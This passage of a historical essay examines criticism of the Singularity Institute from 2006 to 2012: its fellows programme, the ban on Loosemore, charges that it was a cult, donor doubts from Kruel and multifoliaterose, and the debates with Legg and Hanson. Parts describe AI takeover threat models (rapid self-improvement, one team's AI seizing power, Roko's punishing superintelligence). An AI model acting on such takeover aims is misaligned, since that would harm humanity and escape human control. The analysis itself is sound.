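- research on decision theory and on other "non-dangerous" parts of the foundations of AI;
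- academic papers on questions such as how fast AI might take off and what goals it might easily acquire;
- popular articles and videos about the risks;
- work on the Less Wrong wiki and on The Uncertain Future, a website that let visitors enter their own probabilities and see what followed from them.

Salamon's tone was almost the opposite of the earlier page's. She had learned that brilliant people were holding back from getting in touch because they doubted they were good enough, and she told them that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". She asked for people who got things done, took rationality seriously and cared passionately about existential risk. Management experience, a legal background or published papers would count in an applicant's favour. So would "cognitive diversity", which meant any difference from the typical Less Wrong reader that might help someone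 notice what the institute was missing.

A Swedish software developer who had spent five weeks there that summer said he had worked on the Singularity Summit's website and The Uncertain Future, helped with papers, read a great deal, and discussed strange versions of decision theory. He had worried beforehand that he was not talented enough. Another participant had first come as an intern and had since returned as a volunteer to write academic papers. Both warmly recommended the programme.

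Salamon's call offered a room, meals and, if necessary, airfare, "but no other stipend". Some fellows nevertheless received $1,500 a month, and the whole programme cost about $15,000 a month. Over a full year that would be $180,000, more than a quarter of the institute's 2009 income, so donors had good reason to ask what they were getting for it.

Critics complained that few fellows had a record in engineering or academic research, that the institute picked people who already agreed with it, and that it preferred youth to experience. One fellow reported that the institute's internal scoring gave no credit for administrative tasks. If so, the institute was not rewarding a skill it had asked for, since Salamon had promised extra credit in the call for applicants to those who could reliably "get mundane stuff done".

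The complaint about agreement is the hardest to judge. The Swedish developer said that fellows did not have to share the institute's beliefs and would be able to argue about them as thoroughly as they wanted. But the institute advertised on Less Wrong and SL4, so it hardly needed to test for agreement. Most people who saw the call had already read a lot of Yudkowsky, and those he had failed to persuade were unlikely to give up several weeks to work on his problem. The terms similarly favoured the young, since room and board for a summer is enough for a student but probably not for an engineer with a mortgage and children.

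One critic suggested looking for staff at Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency, rather than on Less Wrong. Yudkowsky replied that these places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted Olympiad winners and other young prodigies, but also "older superstars with experience", and as much variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group. He said that the professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he had to look for talent and speed of learning, and that no job advertisement could describe what he wanted.

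This is a fair defence of not hiring by job title, since nobody in 2009 had ten years' experience in making superintelligence safe, and a successful career at IBM would not show that someone could do it. It is a weaker defence of the Visiting Fellows programme, because most of the work Salamon listed was not genius-level theory. The institute needed people to write papers, run projects and manage websites, and employers can check an applicant's past work in all of these.

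The programme also gave the institute and its fellows a long time to assess each other, with some success. Muehlhauser came as a visiting fellow in 2011 and was running the institute before the end of the year. The Swedish developer looked for a programming job near San Francisco, partly so that he could donate some of his pay. Finding a future director and a few donors could justify spending $15,000 a month even if the fellows' own output was modest, but the institute would have needed to track what the fellows did afterwards to know whether it had.

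### The removal of Richard Loosemore

Richard Loosemore, a researcher in AI and cognitive science, was a frequent and undiplomatic critic of Yudkowsky on SL4. He thought the institute had based its fears on one theoretical kind of AI, which pursues a fixed mathematical measure of value, and that other designs might be far more stable and therefore safer. He later developed this view in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. But the quarrel that ended his time on the list was about a psychology experiment.

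In May 2006, during an argument about how far to trust forecasts of the future, Yudkowsky posted part of a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* to the list. It described the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had told students about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second answer. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, each detail that forecasters add to a story makes it less likely, even though it also makes the story more vivid.

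Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, disputed that the students were being irrational. He argued that people in ordinary conversation fill in what a speaker leaves out. Someone who hears "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" will naturally take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, and on that reading the students' answer is sensible. An experimenter would have to say that Linda might or might not be a feminist to ask the question properly.

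Loosemore had a separate explanation for an experiment in which the students could not compare the two options. One group estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave a higher figure. Loosemore suggested that the first group had never thought of earthquakes, while the second took for granted that the earthquake would cause the flood and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake. He said this was only a possible explanation and that somebody would have to test it.

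Yudkowsky answered that researchers had disproved the conversational explanation long ago, and that Loosemore had plainly not read their extensive literature. He was largely right on the main point. Tversky and Kahneman had tested almost the wording that Loosemore proposed, telling people that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. Fewer people made the mistake, but more than half still did, so the ambiguity explained only part of the effect.

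They had also asked people to bet real money on one of three sequences of red and green dice rolls. Most chose a sequence that contained a shorter one on the list, so it could never be the better bet. Loosemore tried the puzzle and gave the same wrong answer. He blamed haste and noticing the proportions of red and green, and mocked the idea that this made him irrational. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that, according to the standard theory, people judge by exactly this kind of resemblance instead of by probability.

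But Yudkowsky then said that Loosemore did not know the field existed. Loosemore had named several psychologists whose views he thought were close to his own, and Yudkowsky looked up two of them and found no work on the subject. The list also included Barbara Mellers, who had published a study of the Linda problem in 2001 with Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about the problem and had designed the experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter.

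The next day Loosemore (2006) reposted his argument in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* and asked a broader question. Would researchers who believed that thinking ought to consist of calculating probabilities, and that the human mind was a poor design, notice evidence that the mind was doing something subtler and more powerful? His question resembles Hibbard's complaint about the institute's reliance on Bayesian reasoning, and it deserved an answer even if Loosemore had misread the Linda experiments.

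Within days Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from the list, and soon afterwards he told the other members to stop discussing the matter. On 25 August Yudkowsky had called Loosemore ignorant but declined to accuse him of bluffing. Now he accused him of dishonesty as well. According to Loosemore, the ban came just after he had offered to accept the verdict of any outside expert proposed by anyone on the list.

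Former list members and Less Wrong readers were still arguing about this in 2012, when Loosemore described the institute's supporters as "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". One member who had seen many of the messages said Yudkowsky had dismissed Loosemore as a stupid troll when he obviously wasn't one. The member also remembered that SL4 went quiet for months and that many people moved to a new list started by Goertzel. Another thought Yudkowsky was basically right but the ban was excessive, because Yudkowsky had put up with a more tiresome member for years. Others found Loosemore careless with the truth, and some thought it absurd to call for an adjudicator in a scientific argument.

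Asking for an adjudicator was not absurd, since Kahneman had agreed to one on the same question. Yudkowsky was entitled to remove disruptive people from a list he had founded, but he was also Loosemore's main opponent in the argument, and the ban would have looked much better if somebody else had imposed it.

### Was it a cult?

Others had been calling the movement a cult for reasons that had little to do with SL4. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician and persistent critic of transhumanism, called its believers "Robot Cultists". He thought that their hopes for superintelligence, vastly longer lives and limitless wealth were religious hopes in technical language. He argued that believers held these hopes as members of a subculture, and so took criticism of the ideas as an attack on their identity.

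James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading transhumanist, made a milder comparison in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He grouped belief in the Singularity with the many past movements that expected a sudden transformation of the world. He warned that such expectations lead people into excessive hope, fatalism and sectarian quarrels, but he also thought they could motivate people to deal with a real danger.

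Both comparisons concern the form of the belief. People have often been wrong in this particular way, which is a reason to check the belief carefully, but a forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be correct. The comparisons also provide little evidence about how the institute treated the people who worked for it.

Yudkowsky addressed the subject in a series of essays in December 2007. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" he argued that any group of people, even one with a good idea, will drift into admiring its own side and despising outsiders unless its members keep working against it. He therefore thought it more useful to ask how cultish a group was, and in what respects, than whether it was a cult. "Guardians of Ayn Rand" described how Rand, a novelist who praised reason and independence, ended up with followers who deferred to her about everything. He thought her mistake was to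 treat her philosophy as finished, whereas scientists expect later generations to surpass even the greatest of them.

"Cultish Countercultishness" addresses people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult. It argues that asking the members doesn't help, because members of a real cult would also say no. It also argues that strange beliefs are not the problem, and that someone who is terrified of conforming may refuse to agree with others even when the others are right. It advises people to look at whether the group reasons well and whether it does terrible things to its members.

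This is better advice than counting resemblances to religion, but it doesn't tell an outsider how the institute would score. Yudkowsky's argument also implies that writing well about cults would not protect him from running one. Another essay in the series, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", illustrates this. It argues that when moderate doubters leave a group, the people who remain become more extreme. Moderators should therefore hesitate to throw out articulate troublemakers, whose presence makes milder disagreement feel normal. Yudkowsky, who had banned Loosemore sixteen months earlier, added that this theory might not have served him very well in practice.

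People who called the institute a cult could mean that it would not listen to criticism, that it depended on one man, or that it cut its members off from ordinary life. These were separate charges, and the evidence was much stronger for some than for others.

The record on criticism was mixed. Besides the ban, critics could point to Yudkowsky's advice about disagreement. In the comments on Salamon's call, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a lot about decision theory, said he got nervous when his reasoning differed from nearly everyone else's. Yudkowsky replied that this was only a fear of losing status. He wrote that large numbers of people are incompetent so often that Dai should learn to say "people are crazy, the world is mad" and move on, and that spending a lot of time explaining away their opinions would be bad for his mental health.

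Dai objected that he needed a reason to think he was more rational than the people he disagreed with. He had in mind a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky answered that Dai *was* more rational than the vast majority of them, and asked why Dai should doubt Yudkowsky's word. Robin Hanson then asked what test had established this, and wrote that if the world was crazy, "then very likely so are you".

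Yudkowsky did make an exception, saying that anyone who seriously suspected that others knew something should go and look. Looking only in such cases is a reasonable way for one busy person to save time. It is riskier for a small group whose members have read the same essays, because they may share a mistake that only an outsider would notice. It is also a little odd to reassure someone that he thinks independently by asking him to trust the founder's opinion of him.

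Yudkowsky did allow criticism. Hanson said all this on a site that Yudkowsky had launched, readers in the same discussion mocked the seed AI page without anyone stopping them, and Yudkowsky had conceded a good deal to Hibbard in 2003. But he also had strong views about the right of moderators to exclude people, and in 2009 he wrote that a community whose moderators were seriously abusive was probably not worth saving anyway. Exclusion mattered more here than on an ordinary forum because the institute got much of its outside review on SL4 and Less Wrong, and critics who left stopped providing it. In 2010 critics gained another example when Yudkowsky deleted a post by a contributor called Roko.

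The best-supported criticism was that the institute depended on Yudkowsky. He had written nearly all of its theory, founded its mailing list and website, and set the standard for the programmers it hoped to hire. By 2010 readers were asking who could succeed him. The institute had begun to spread some of the work. Michael Vassar became its president in 2009, and Yudkowsky said that Vassar's circle, including Salamon, were "more effective cooperators" than he was. This change helped with recruiting and organisation more than with research. In his essay on Rand, Yudkowsky had written that a healthy movement expects its founder to be overtaken, but his hiring standard left very few people who might overtake him.

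The charge that the institute isolated people had the least evidence behind it. Fellows did live together, often without pay, and Salamon invited them to consider "long term life paths" among people who she said had transformed her world, which is a fairly intense setting for a twenty-year-old. But the Swedish developer had come during a holiday from his job and was now looking for another ordinary job. When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of school asked how to become useful, Salamon told him to email her and advised him to learn mathematics, physics or programming, improve his social skills, and exercise. No critic in these years seems to have documented the institute pressing someone to break with family or friends. However, the fellows who publicly described the house did so under a recruiting post, where unhappy fellows were less likely to write, and some former staff gave much darker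 accounts many years later.

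## Doubts among Less Wrong readers and donors, 2010

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German who wrote on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, published a post there called "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" He had given the institute money, had linked to it from his home page for years, and often recommended Yudkowsky's essays to strangers. But by his own account he had failed secondary school, and he did not see how someone like him could judge whether the case for the institute was any good. The post drew more than 500 comments.

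### What an outsider could check

Kruel could follow many of the arguments individually, but he worried about the case as a whole because each estimate seemed to rest on other estimates, and he could not find the data behind them. He called the case a castle in the air. He wrote that a story can be consistent throughout and still be fiction, and that nobody outside the institute appeared to have examined this one. He asked how many supporters could retrace the reasoning that had persuaded them.

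Kruel also wondered why other people who knew the argument weren't acting on it. Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil, Drexler and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had all thought about very advanced technology. As far as Kruel could see, none of them was giving the institute everything he had or using all his influence to warn people.

Commenters had some good answers to this. Vinge had written that the human race might die out. The philosopher David Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 was somewhat more likely than not and took the possible disasters seriously, but he had said nothing in public until the institute invited him to its 2009 Summit. He said the subject carried a stigma. Carl Shulman, then one of the institute's Visiting Fellows, reported that Hanson put the chance that a small group's AI would race ahead and take over the world at about 1%, but the existential risk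 from AI of all kinds at between 1% and 50%.

The silence of experts proves less than Kruel supposed, because some of them were worried and had reasons for keeping quiet. Hanson's figures are still a problem for the institute, because they give donors a reason to fund work on AI risk but much less reason to fund a small team that hopes to build the AI itself.

Kruel had used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, as an example of a conclusion that Less Wrong relied on too heavily. In his first reply, Yudkowsky asked whether Kruel had read the long series of essays on the subject. If not, Yudkowsky told him, he should read them and then try discussing many-worlds with his clever friends. He would learn that they and his favourite science fiction writers were "not remotely close to the rationality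 standards of Less Wrong". If Kruel had read the essays and still could not see that they were right, Yudkowsky said, then his real question was what a person should believe about the institute if he was not intelligent enough to follow its arguments.

Several readers disliked this. One, who accepted many-worlds himself, said that a newcomer with only school physics was right to hesitate before adopting a disputed position from a blog. Another said he would have had no way to tell if Yudkowsky had invented all the physics. Kruel had very much the same problem, and reading more of Yudkowsky would not have solved it. Yudkowsky could fairly expect critics to read an argument before calling it wrong, but they didn't need to read all of it to ask who else had checked it.

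Yudkowsky had taken Kruel for someone who always finds another excuse not to help. When Kruel told him about the donations, Yudkowsky apologised and added that a post like this ought to mention them, though the post already had. One regular reader worried that donors would expect special treatment. A donor's doubts are no better founded than anybody else's, and an institute looking for new donors had good reason to answer people who had not yet given.

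### Long chains and separate routes

Simple arithmetic can illustrate Kruel's worry about estimates resting on estimates. If a conclusion needs five steps, and each is 90% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such steps, it is about 35%. Yudkowsky had made the same point to SL4 in 2006 about adding details to a forecast.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion raise its probability. If two such arguments each have a 59% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, there is about an 83% chance that at least one is sound. But if the two five-step arguments share their first four steps, the second adds very little, and the figure is about 65%. Nearly every argument for the institute depended on people being able to build a machine much more intelligent than themselves and on that machine being able to gain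 power quickly, so a doubt about either would weaken many of them at once.

A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he thought every link in his reasoning was close to certain, or whether the links formed a web that would hold if a few of them broke. Yudkowsky replied that the case was not a long chain. The positive arguments were short, he wrote, and most of the length came from answering an endless supply of bad objections. His main forecasts were "antipredictions", meaning claims that sound bold but only deny that one narrow outcome will occur. For example, he held that most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed, and that people need only worry about the fast ones. He also held that most possible minds would not be Friendly, and that most of the obvious ways to make one Friendly would fail. He thought only the argument about self-improvement was even close to complicated.

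This answers the arithmetic, because a claim that covers nearly all the possibilities needs few steps to support it, but it is hard to decide which possibilities to count. Several readers objected that programmers do not choose a mind at random from all possible minds. They design one, test it and try to fix what goes wrong. One of the institute's defenders replied that he had meant the minds people might really build, and retold the story of the network that was supposed to recognise tanks. His argument is better, but it is now a claim about how often engineers get something they didn't intend and whether they notice in time, rather than an antiprediction. A newcomer could reasonably ask for evidence about that.

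A 59% chance of a disaster on this scale, or even a 5% chance, would be reason enough to act. Kruel had said he did not want to put all his eggs in one basket. Yudkowsky told him to reduce the value of each cause by the chance that its claims were false, then give everything to whichever did the most good per dollar. This is right for a small donor, since a few hundred dollars will not use up a charity's best opportunities. But the advice assumes that the donor can make these estimates, and Kruel had just said he could not.

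A reader later tried to show him how the sum might go. Suppose that unfriendly AI has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity within a century, and that spending $10 million a year over that century would cut the risk by a tenth. A billion dollars would then remove a 0.1% chance of extinction. The reader valued this at about a million lives, or $1,000 each, roughly what the best ordinary charities could manage. (With nearly seven billion people alive in 2010, his own assumptions come to about seven million lives, at less than $150 each.)

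Kruel wanted to know where the 1% came from. The reader told him that he would have to supply his own figure, because nobody could observe this danger until it was too late, and that putting the risk at zero would also be an assumption. That is true, but this kind of calculation can give almost any answer, depending on the figures used. The assumption that the money would cut the risk by a tenth is probably even harder to check than the 1%. Kruel asked for a short paper setting out the steps, the variables and the evidence for each, including work by people unconnected to the institute. He was surprised that an organisation asking for donations on these grounds did not already have one.

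### The deleted post

Kruel also had a more specific reason for asking, a July post on Less Wrong in which a contributor called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky replied partly in bold capitals, called Roko an idiot and deleted the post. He thought the idea might harm people who came across it, and he banned discussion of it on the site for five years.

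Kruel heard that some readers, including people working for the institute, had had nightmares about it. The reaction astonished him, though later accounts exaggerated the panic. He wanted to know whether anything could justify the reaction before he decided whether to spread the idea himself. One commenter told him that Yudkowsky was among the most intelligent people on the planet and had worked on these questions for 14 years, so some of what he did would inevitably look bizarre to a beginner. Kruel asked how the commenter could judge that without being as intelligent himself.

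Although a moderator may remove something he sincerely believes will hurt people, Yudkowsky was asking outsiders to trust his judgement about a danger while preventing them from reading the argument for it. One of the institute's firmest supporters, who still had a copy of the post, said he had heard similar arguments before and that it had not changed his mind about anything. For someone already unsure whether the institute's fears had a solid basis, the deletion made it harder to find out.

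### How a donation could do harm

Kruel's post prompted a graduate student in pure mathematics, who wrote as multifoliaterose, to publish four posts of his own about the institute before the end of August. He thought existential risk was a serious subject and wanted more people to work on it. His first post argued that the institute might be driving them away. Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

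1. More people ought to think seriously about existential risk.
2. When listeners hear a speaker say something incredible, they think less of the speaker and also of whatever cause the speaker stands for. They react most strongly when the speaker seems to be claiming a status he hasn't earned.
3. Yudkowsky had said things of this kind. Asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him, he answered that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Listeners could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's, and even if that was true, they had no way of knowing it.
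4. Some able people who heard such things therefore became less willing to consider existential risk than if they had never heard of him. Others, who had not heard them, stayed away from the subject to avoid the association.
5. Donors to the institute were paying to spread this effect, so their money might do more harm than good.

He advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute they would donate once its staff were more careful about what they said.

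The second and fourth steps are plausible, and he had some evidence for them: he had met many gifted mathematicians, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. But these were his own acquaintances, and he could not know how many would have taken up the subject otherwise. The fifth step is the weakest, because it also requires the people put off to outweigh the people attracted. Shulman agreed that the danger was real and that the institute had both helped and harmed the cause's reputation, but he thought the overall effect was positive at the time. Neither of them had counted the people attracted or put off. Multifoliaterose replied that even if Shulman was right, donors would do better to make their gifts conditional.

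He had also corresponded with Vassar, and understood him to think that anyone who could be put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. He warned that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct him. If he reported the view accurately, it was a poor answer. Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, so a sensible person uses the speaker's credibility to decide which ones to look into. Yudkowsky had just done this himself when he judged from the look of Kruel's post that Kruel was not worth much of his time.

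Wei Dai made the better objection that statements shaped to suit one audience can lose another, and that some people supported the institute *because* of its most surprising ideas. He also asked what Yudkowsky should say if a potential donor wanted to know whether he thought his work was the most valuable in the world. Multifoliaterose answered that organisations often leave some things unsaid unless somebody asks. Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, thought that sounding less confident than one was amounted to lying. That seems too strict, since a speaker can give his reasons before his conclusion without misleading anybody.

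A commenter called orthonormal drew a different conclusion from the same worry, arguing that anyone who thought the most important task was to give the public an academically respectable account of existential risk should fund the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Donors could then have supported the cause without funding Yudkowsky's remarks, and multifoliaterose later admitted that he should have discussed this option.

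The post may also have caused some of the damage it warned about. Multifoliaterose had written only that people could interpret Yudkowsky as claiming supreme importance, but one reader promptly wrote that Yudkowsky was calling himself the most important person in history. The reader added that he would not donate to the institute even if Yudkowsky stopped saying this.

### AI compared with other dangers

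In the next post, multifoliaterose asked why the institute was so sure that AI should take priority over nuclear war, asteroids or the exhaustion of natural resources. He thought a confident answer needed a numerical comparison, and he knew of none that the institute had published.

Multifoliaterose granted that AI should come first if Yudkowsky was right about the timing. Yudkowsky had said that superintelligence would probably arrive within one to ten decades, and more likely towards the early end, but multifoliaterose had not found a detailed argument for this. When some supporters said that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from everything else, he answered that humanity would first have to survive until somebody built one. Nesov argued that whether AI took twenty years or a thousand, people would have to work out their values precisely enough for a machine to act on them, or the future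 would drift away from those values. Multifoliaterose respected this argument but thought that more urgent dangers might deserve the money first.

Other readers said that AI was the most neglected of the risks. He replied that people may neglect a problem because they can do nothing about it. Shulman answered that engineered diseases, nuclear war and climate change attract money because smaller versions of them kill people or worry voters, and work on those also gives some protection against the worst cases. AI had no smaller version that frightened people in 2010, so he expected that a modest amount of money could still pay for some easy and useful work.

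Multifoliaterose's own candidate was a programme to deflect asteroids, which he assumed would cost a few hundred million dollars at most. A commenter had estimated that a major asteroid strike happens once every 700,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. At that rate, even a perfect defence would do no more good than cutting a 1% risk from AI by a seventieth. The comparison favours AI only if work on AI cuts the risk by that much. Nobody could show whether the institute's research was reducing the risk by a seventieth or not at all, whereas astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate whether it will hit the Earth.

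In the same post, multifoliaterose interpreted Yudkowsky's remark about the standards of Less Wrong as a request to trust the institute because its people were brilliant. He responded with the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left his institute in 1970 and campaigned for the survival of the human race. According to a colleague, Grothendieck knew so little about politics that when the 1965 French presidential election went to a second round, he asked whether France would no longer have a president.

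Several readers objected that Yudkowsky had been talking about rationality, not intelligence, and cited Grothendieck as a perfect example of someone intelligent but not rational. They were right about what Yudkowsky had said. But a mathematician can show his ability by proving theorems, and it is much less clear how a group could show a stranger that it is unusually rational.

### Self-doubt and accountability

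The third post was about whether Yudkowsky doubted his own importance enough. In the discussion, multifoliaterose said he had very little confidence in Yudkowsky's project. He later explained that he meant only the plan for Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer colleagues to build a Friendly AI on their own, not Yudkowsky's writing or efforts to interest other people. Many readers found the criticism too personal.

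A commenter called prase made the same point without discussing anyone's character. Prase argued that if a cause lies far in the future and rests mostly on speculation, its supporters have no fixed point against which to correct their biases, and may greatly overrate its importance. This argument is harder to dismiss than a complaint about one man's ego, because it applies to anyone who works on the distant future, however modest.

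In the last post, Multifoliaterose drew on the standards of GiveWell, which later made its own assessment of the institute. He wrote that donors should assume the worst about charities that were not open and accountable, and he recommended that the institute publish a list of its mistakes, as GiveWell did. He also said that VillageReach and Stop TB, two charities GiveWell recommended, were better choices even for donors who cared mainly about the distant future.

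Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, gave the fullest reply. He pointed out that GiveWell was about the only charity with a public list of mistakes, so the institute was not unusual in lacking one. He wrote that a tuberculosis charity can count cases, but nobody can measure how much safer early-stage research has made the world. He compared trying to do so to judging the Manhattan Project halfway through by the number of cities it had destroyed.

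Alexander admitted that the institute looked terrible from the outside, because it had no measurable results and its staff sounded like mad scientists. But he argued that someone who went only by such general patterns would also have predicted that Barack Obama would lose in 2008, even when he was well ahead in the polls, because no black candidate had ever become president. Alexander thought that the Sequences and years of contact with the institute's people were extra evidence, as the polls had been for Obama. They did not fully convince him, but he thought even a small chance of preventing the end of the world was worth taking seriously.

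The polls are a fairly weak comparison because anyone could read them. Alexander's extra evidence came largely from the institute's own writing and from friendly contact with its staff, and the people who had the most of it were those the institute had already persuaded. His comparison with the Manhattan Project also leaves out that its directors knew by December 1942 that a reactor worked, even though they could not yet count destroyed cities. Early research can have tests of its own, and a donor could reasonably have asked the institute what its tests were.

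Multifoliaterose answered that accountability also meant engaging with critics, and that GiveWell did this far better. He gave the institute some credit because Vassar had written to him at length, another staff member had thanked him for his first two posts and promised a response, and nobody had deleted anything he wrote.

### What the critic took back

A month later, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, multifoliaterose listed eight mistakes he had made. He had started during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer, had offered very little praise alongside his criticism, and had kept posting while angry. He had attacked Yudkowsky personally before trying anything gentler, and had announced his low opinion of the project before giving his reasons. He had shown no drafts to the institute's supporters. He had not explained that he was sceptical of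 *all* charities until they produced evidence, so readers thought he was singling this one out. He had also recommended charities in poor countries, which made it look as if he wanted money moved away from existential risk altogether. Shulman found that recommendation "baffling" as advice to people worried about the distant future.

Most of these are mistakes of presentation, but the failure to consult a supporter had also affected the substance. In long conversations after the posts came out, Shulman told him about activities that he had not known of and now thought valuable, and he realised that he had misread some of the institute's policies. He did not say which, so his change of mind is hard for others to assess. It also supports one of his complaints, because a careful critic had been unable to learn these things from what the institute published.

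In February 2014 he added notes to the posts saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative, and that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had believed. He also wrote that the institute had changed a great deal since 2010 and that the criticisms no longer applied.

### Kruel's letters to AI researchers

Kruel continued his criticism in early 2011 with *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, which described how a famous opponent might portray them as a cult, with a heaven and a hell, appeals for money and contempt for mainstream experts. He suggested a short introduction for newcomers, clear accounts, paid reviews by independent experts, and a separate site for discussing the institute. One reader complained that he was repeating the same grievances. Kruel replied that he had only begun posting the previous August, because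 of "a public relations disaster".

Another reader, who was writing a guide of the kind Kruel wanted, agreed with much of this. He noted that the institute had published no articles in peer-reviewed journals in ten years. Newcomers had to read hundreds of pages full of private terminology to find out why simple designs for a moral machine would fail, which made the institute look deliberately obscure. He also believed that Yudkowsky had been ahead of the academic field of machine ethics since about 2001. If he was right, the institute's best evidence was in writing that experts were unlikely to read.

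Kruel had meanwhile started to collect outside opinions. One of the first experts he wrote to in 2010, who had apparently not examined Yudkowsky's arguments, dismissed his work as the musings of a high-school dropout who had never written a computer program. Readers soon pointed out that this was false, and Kruel added a warning to the quotation. The same expert recommended a book on machine morality as a more serious treatment, but a reader who knew the book noted that it discussed Yudkowsky's ideas.

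Kruel later sent AI researchers questions about advanced AI and its dangers and posted their answers on Less Wrong. Many readers welcomed the answers, and some found them thoughtful. But one wrote that Kruel did not understand the institute's claims or how they fitted together, and that his letters made him look like a crank. This reader could hardly imagine a better way to prejudice researchers against the subject. Multifoliaterose had made the same argument about credibility, but this reader applied it to a critic of the institute.

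Kruel thought this unfair. He had asked for comments on his questions before sending them, had asked the institute how to answer the replies, and had never claimed to represent it. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, had listed the interviews as a useful thing for volunteers to do. Kruel also doubted that anyone could ask strangers about such a subject without sounding a little odd. He could have told the researchers to read the Sequences first, but they had no reason to think that Yudkowsky knew something they didn't. If he hadn't asked them, he would have had to take Yudkowsky's word on the subject, and he still couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky knew what he was talking about.

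## AI builders and economists against proving safety first, 2006 to 2012

A few critics knew the institute's arguments far better than the researchers Kruel wrote to. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel were trying to build AGI, and Robin Hanson had let Yudkowsky write on his blog. All three thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but none believed that a small team should prove a design safe before anyone built it.

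### Shane Legg and the limits of proof

Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, but in 2006 he was working on a doctorate in Switzerland. That year he published a sketch of a proof that nobody could ever prove an AI Friendly. The sketch did not hold up, as the blogger Artir recalled in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016). Legg did, however, prove a related theorem about programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. It runs roughly as follows:

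1. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.
2. For any predictor, somebody can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and then prints the opposite digit. The predictor gets that sequence wrong every time.
3. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that always defeats it would be among those it was supposed to learn.
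4. By a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any formal system of mathematics has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that a particular program is complex. Very powerful predictors exist, but past that limit nobody working in the system can prove that a given program is one of them.

This was much more careful than Hibbard's use of Gödel, but it is hard to extend from prediction to safety. One of Artir's readers understood the 2006 sketch to say that an AI can't be proved both powerful and safe, because that would require proving it powerful, which is impossible for similar reasons. The reader added that one could instead prove only that *if* the AI is powerful, it is safe. Designers can also choose to build systems that are easier to prove things about. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, but programmers can often prove that a program will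 stop if they wrote it with that proof in mind.

Legg's practical objection was more troublesome. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he had summed up Yudkowsky's policy as solving Friendliness first and building AGI afterwards. He thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He argued that the institute would probably lose the race and have no effect on the outcome, because it was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if that wasn't very safe.

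Vladimir Nesov answered that there was no point in finishing sooner with a plan that didn't lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky added that researchers would not see what solving the problem required of them until they could forget about their rivals and the time pressure.

Those replies would be enough if the institute controlled whether anyone built an AGI, but it controlled only what it built itself. If another team was going to switch on an AGI anyway, a rough safety measure that the team would use might do more good than a perfect one that came too late. A later Less Wrong post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, used made-up numbers to compare a 10% chance of finding a completely safe method, which gives a 10% chance of safety, with a 40% chance of finding a method that works 40% of the time, which gives 16%.

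### Whether one team could outrun the economy

Legg assumed that the first powerful machine would probably be the one that mattered, but Hanson did not. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias for several weeks in late 2008. They later collected the posts in a book, with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow far faster, and he expected machine intelligence to do the same, with output perhaps doubling every month or so instead of about every fifteen years. But no single farm, factory or country had kept the earlier gains to itself. Useful knowledge came in many small pieces from many places, and people copied it, bought it or hired those who had it. A project that tried to invent everything alone would fall behind projects that traded. Hanson therefore expected many AIs to improve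 together and did not think a team of a dozen people could get far ahead of them.

Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would break this pattern. He compared its self-improvement to the reaction in a nuclear reactor, which dies away if each split atom causes slightly less than one more to split but keeps growing if it causes slightly more than one. He also noted that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees did not share in what humans achieved. He thought a few deep insights about design might matter more than vast knowledge, so one AI in a basement could overtake everybody.

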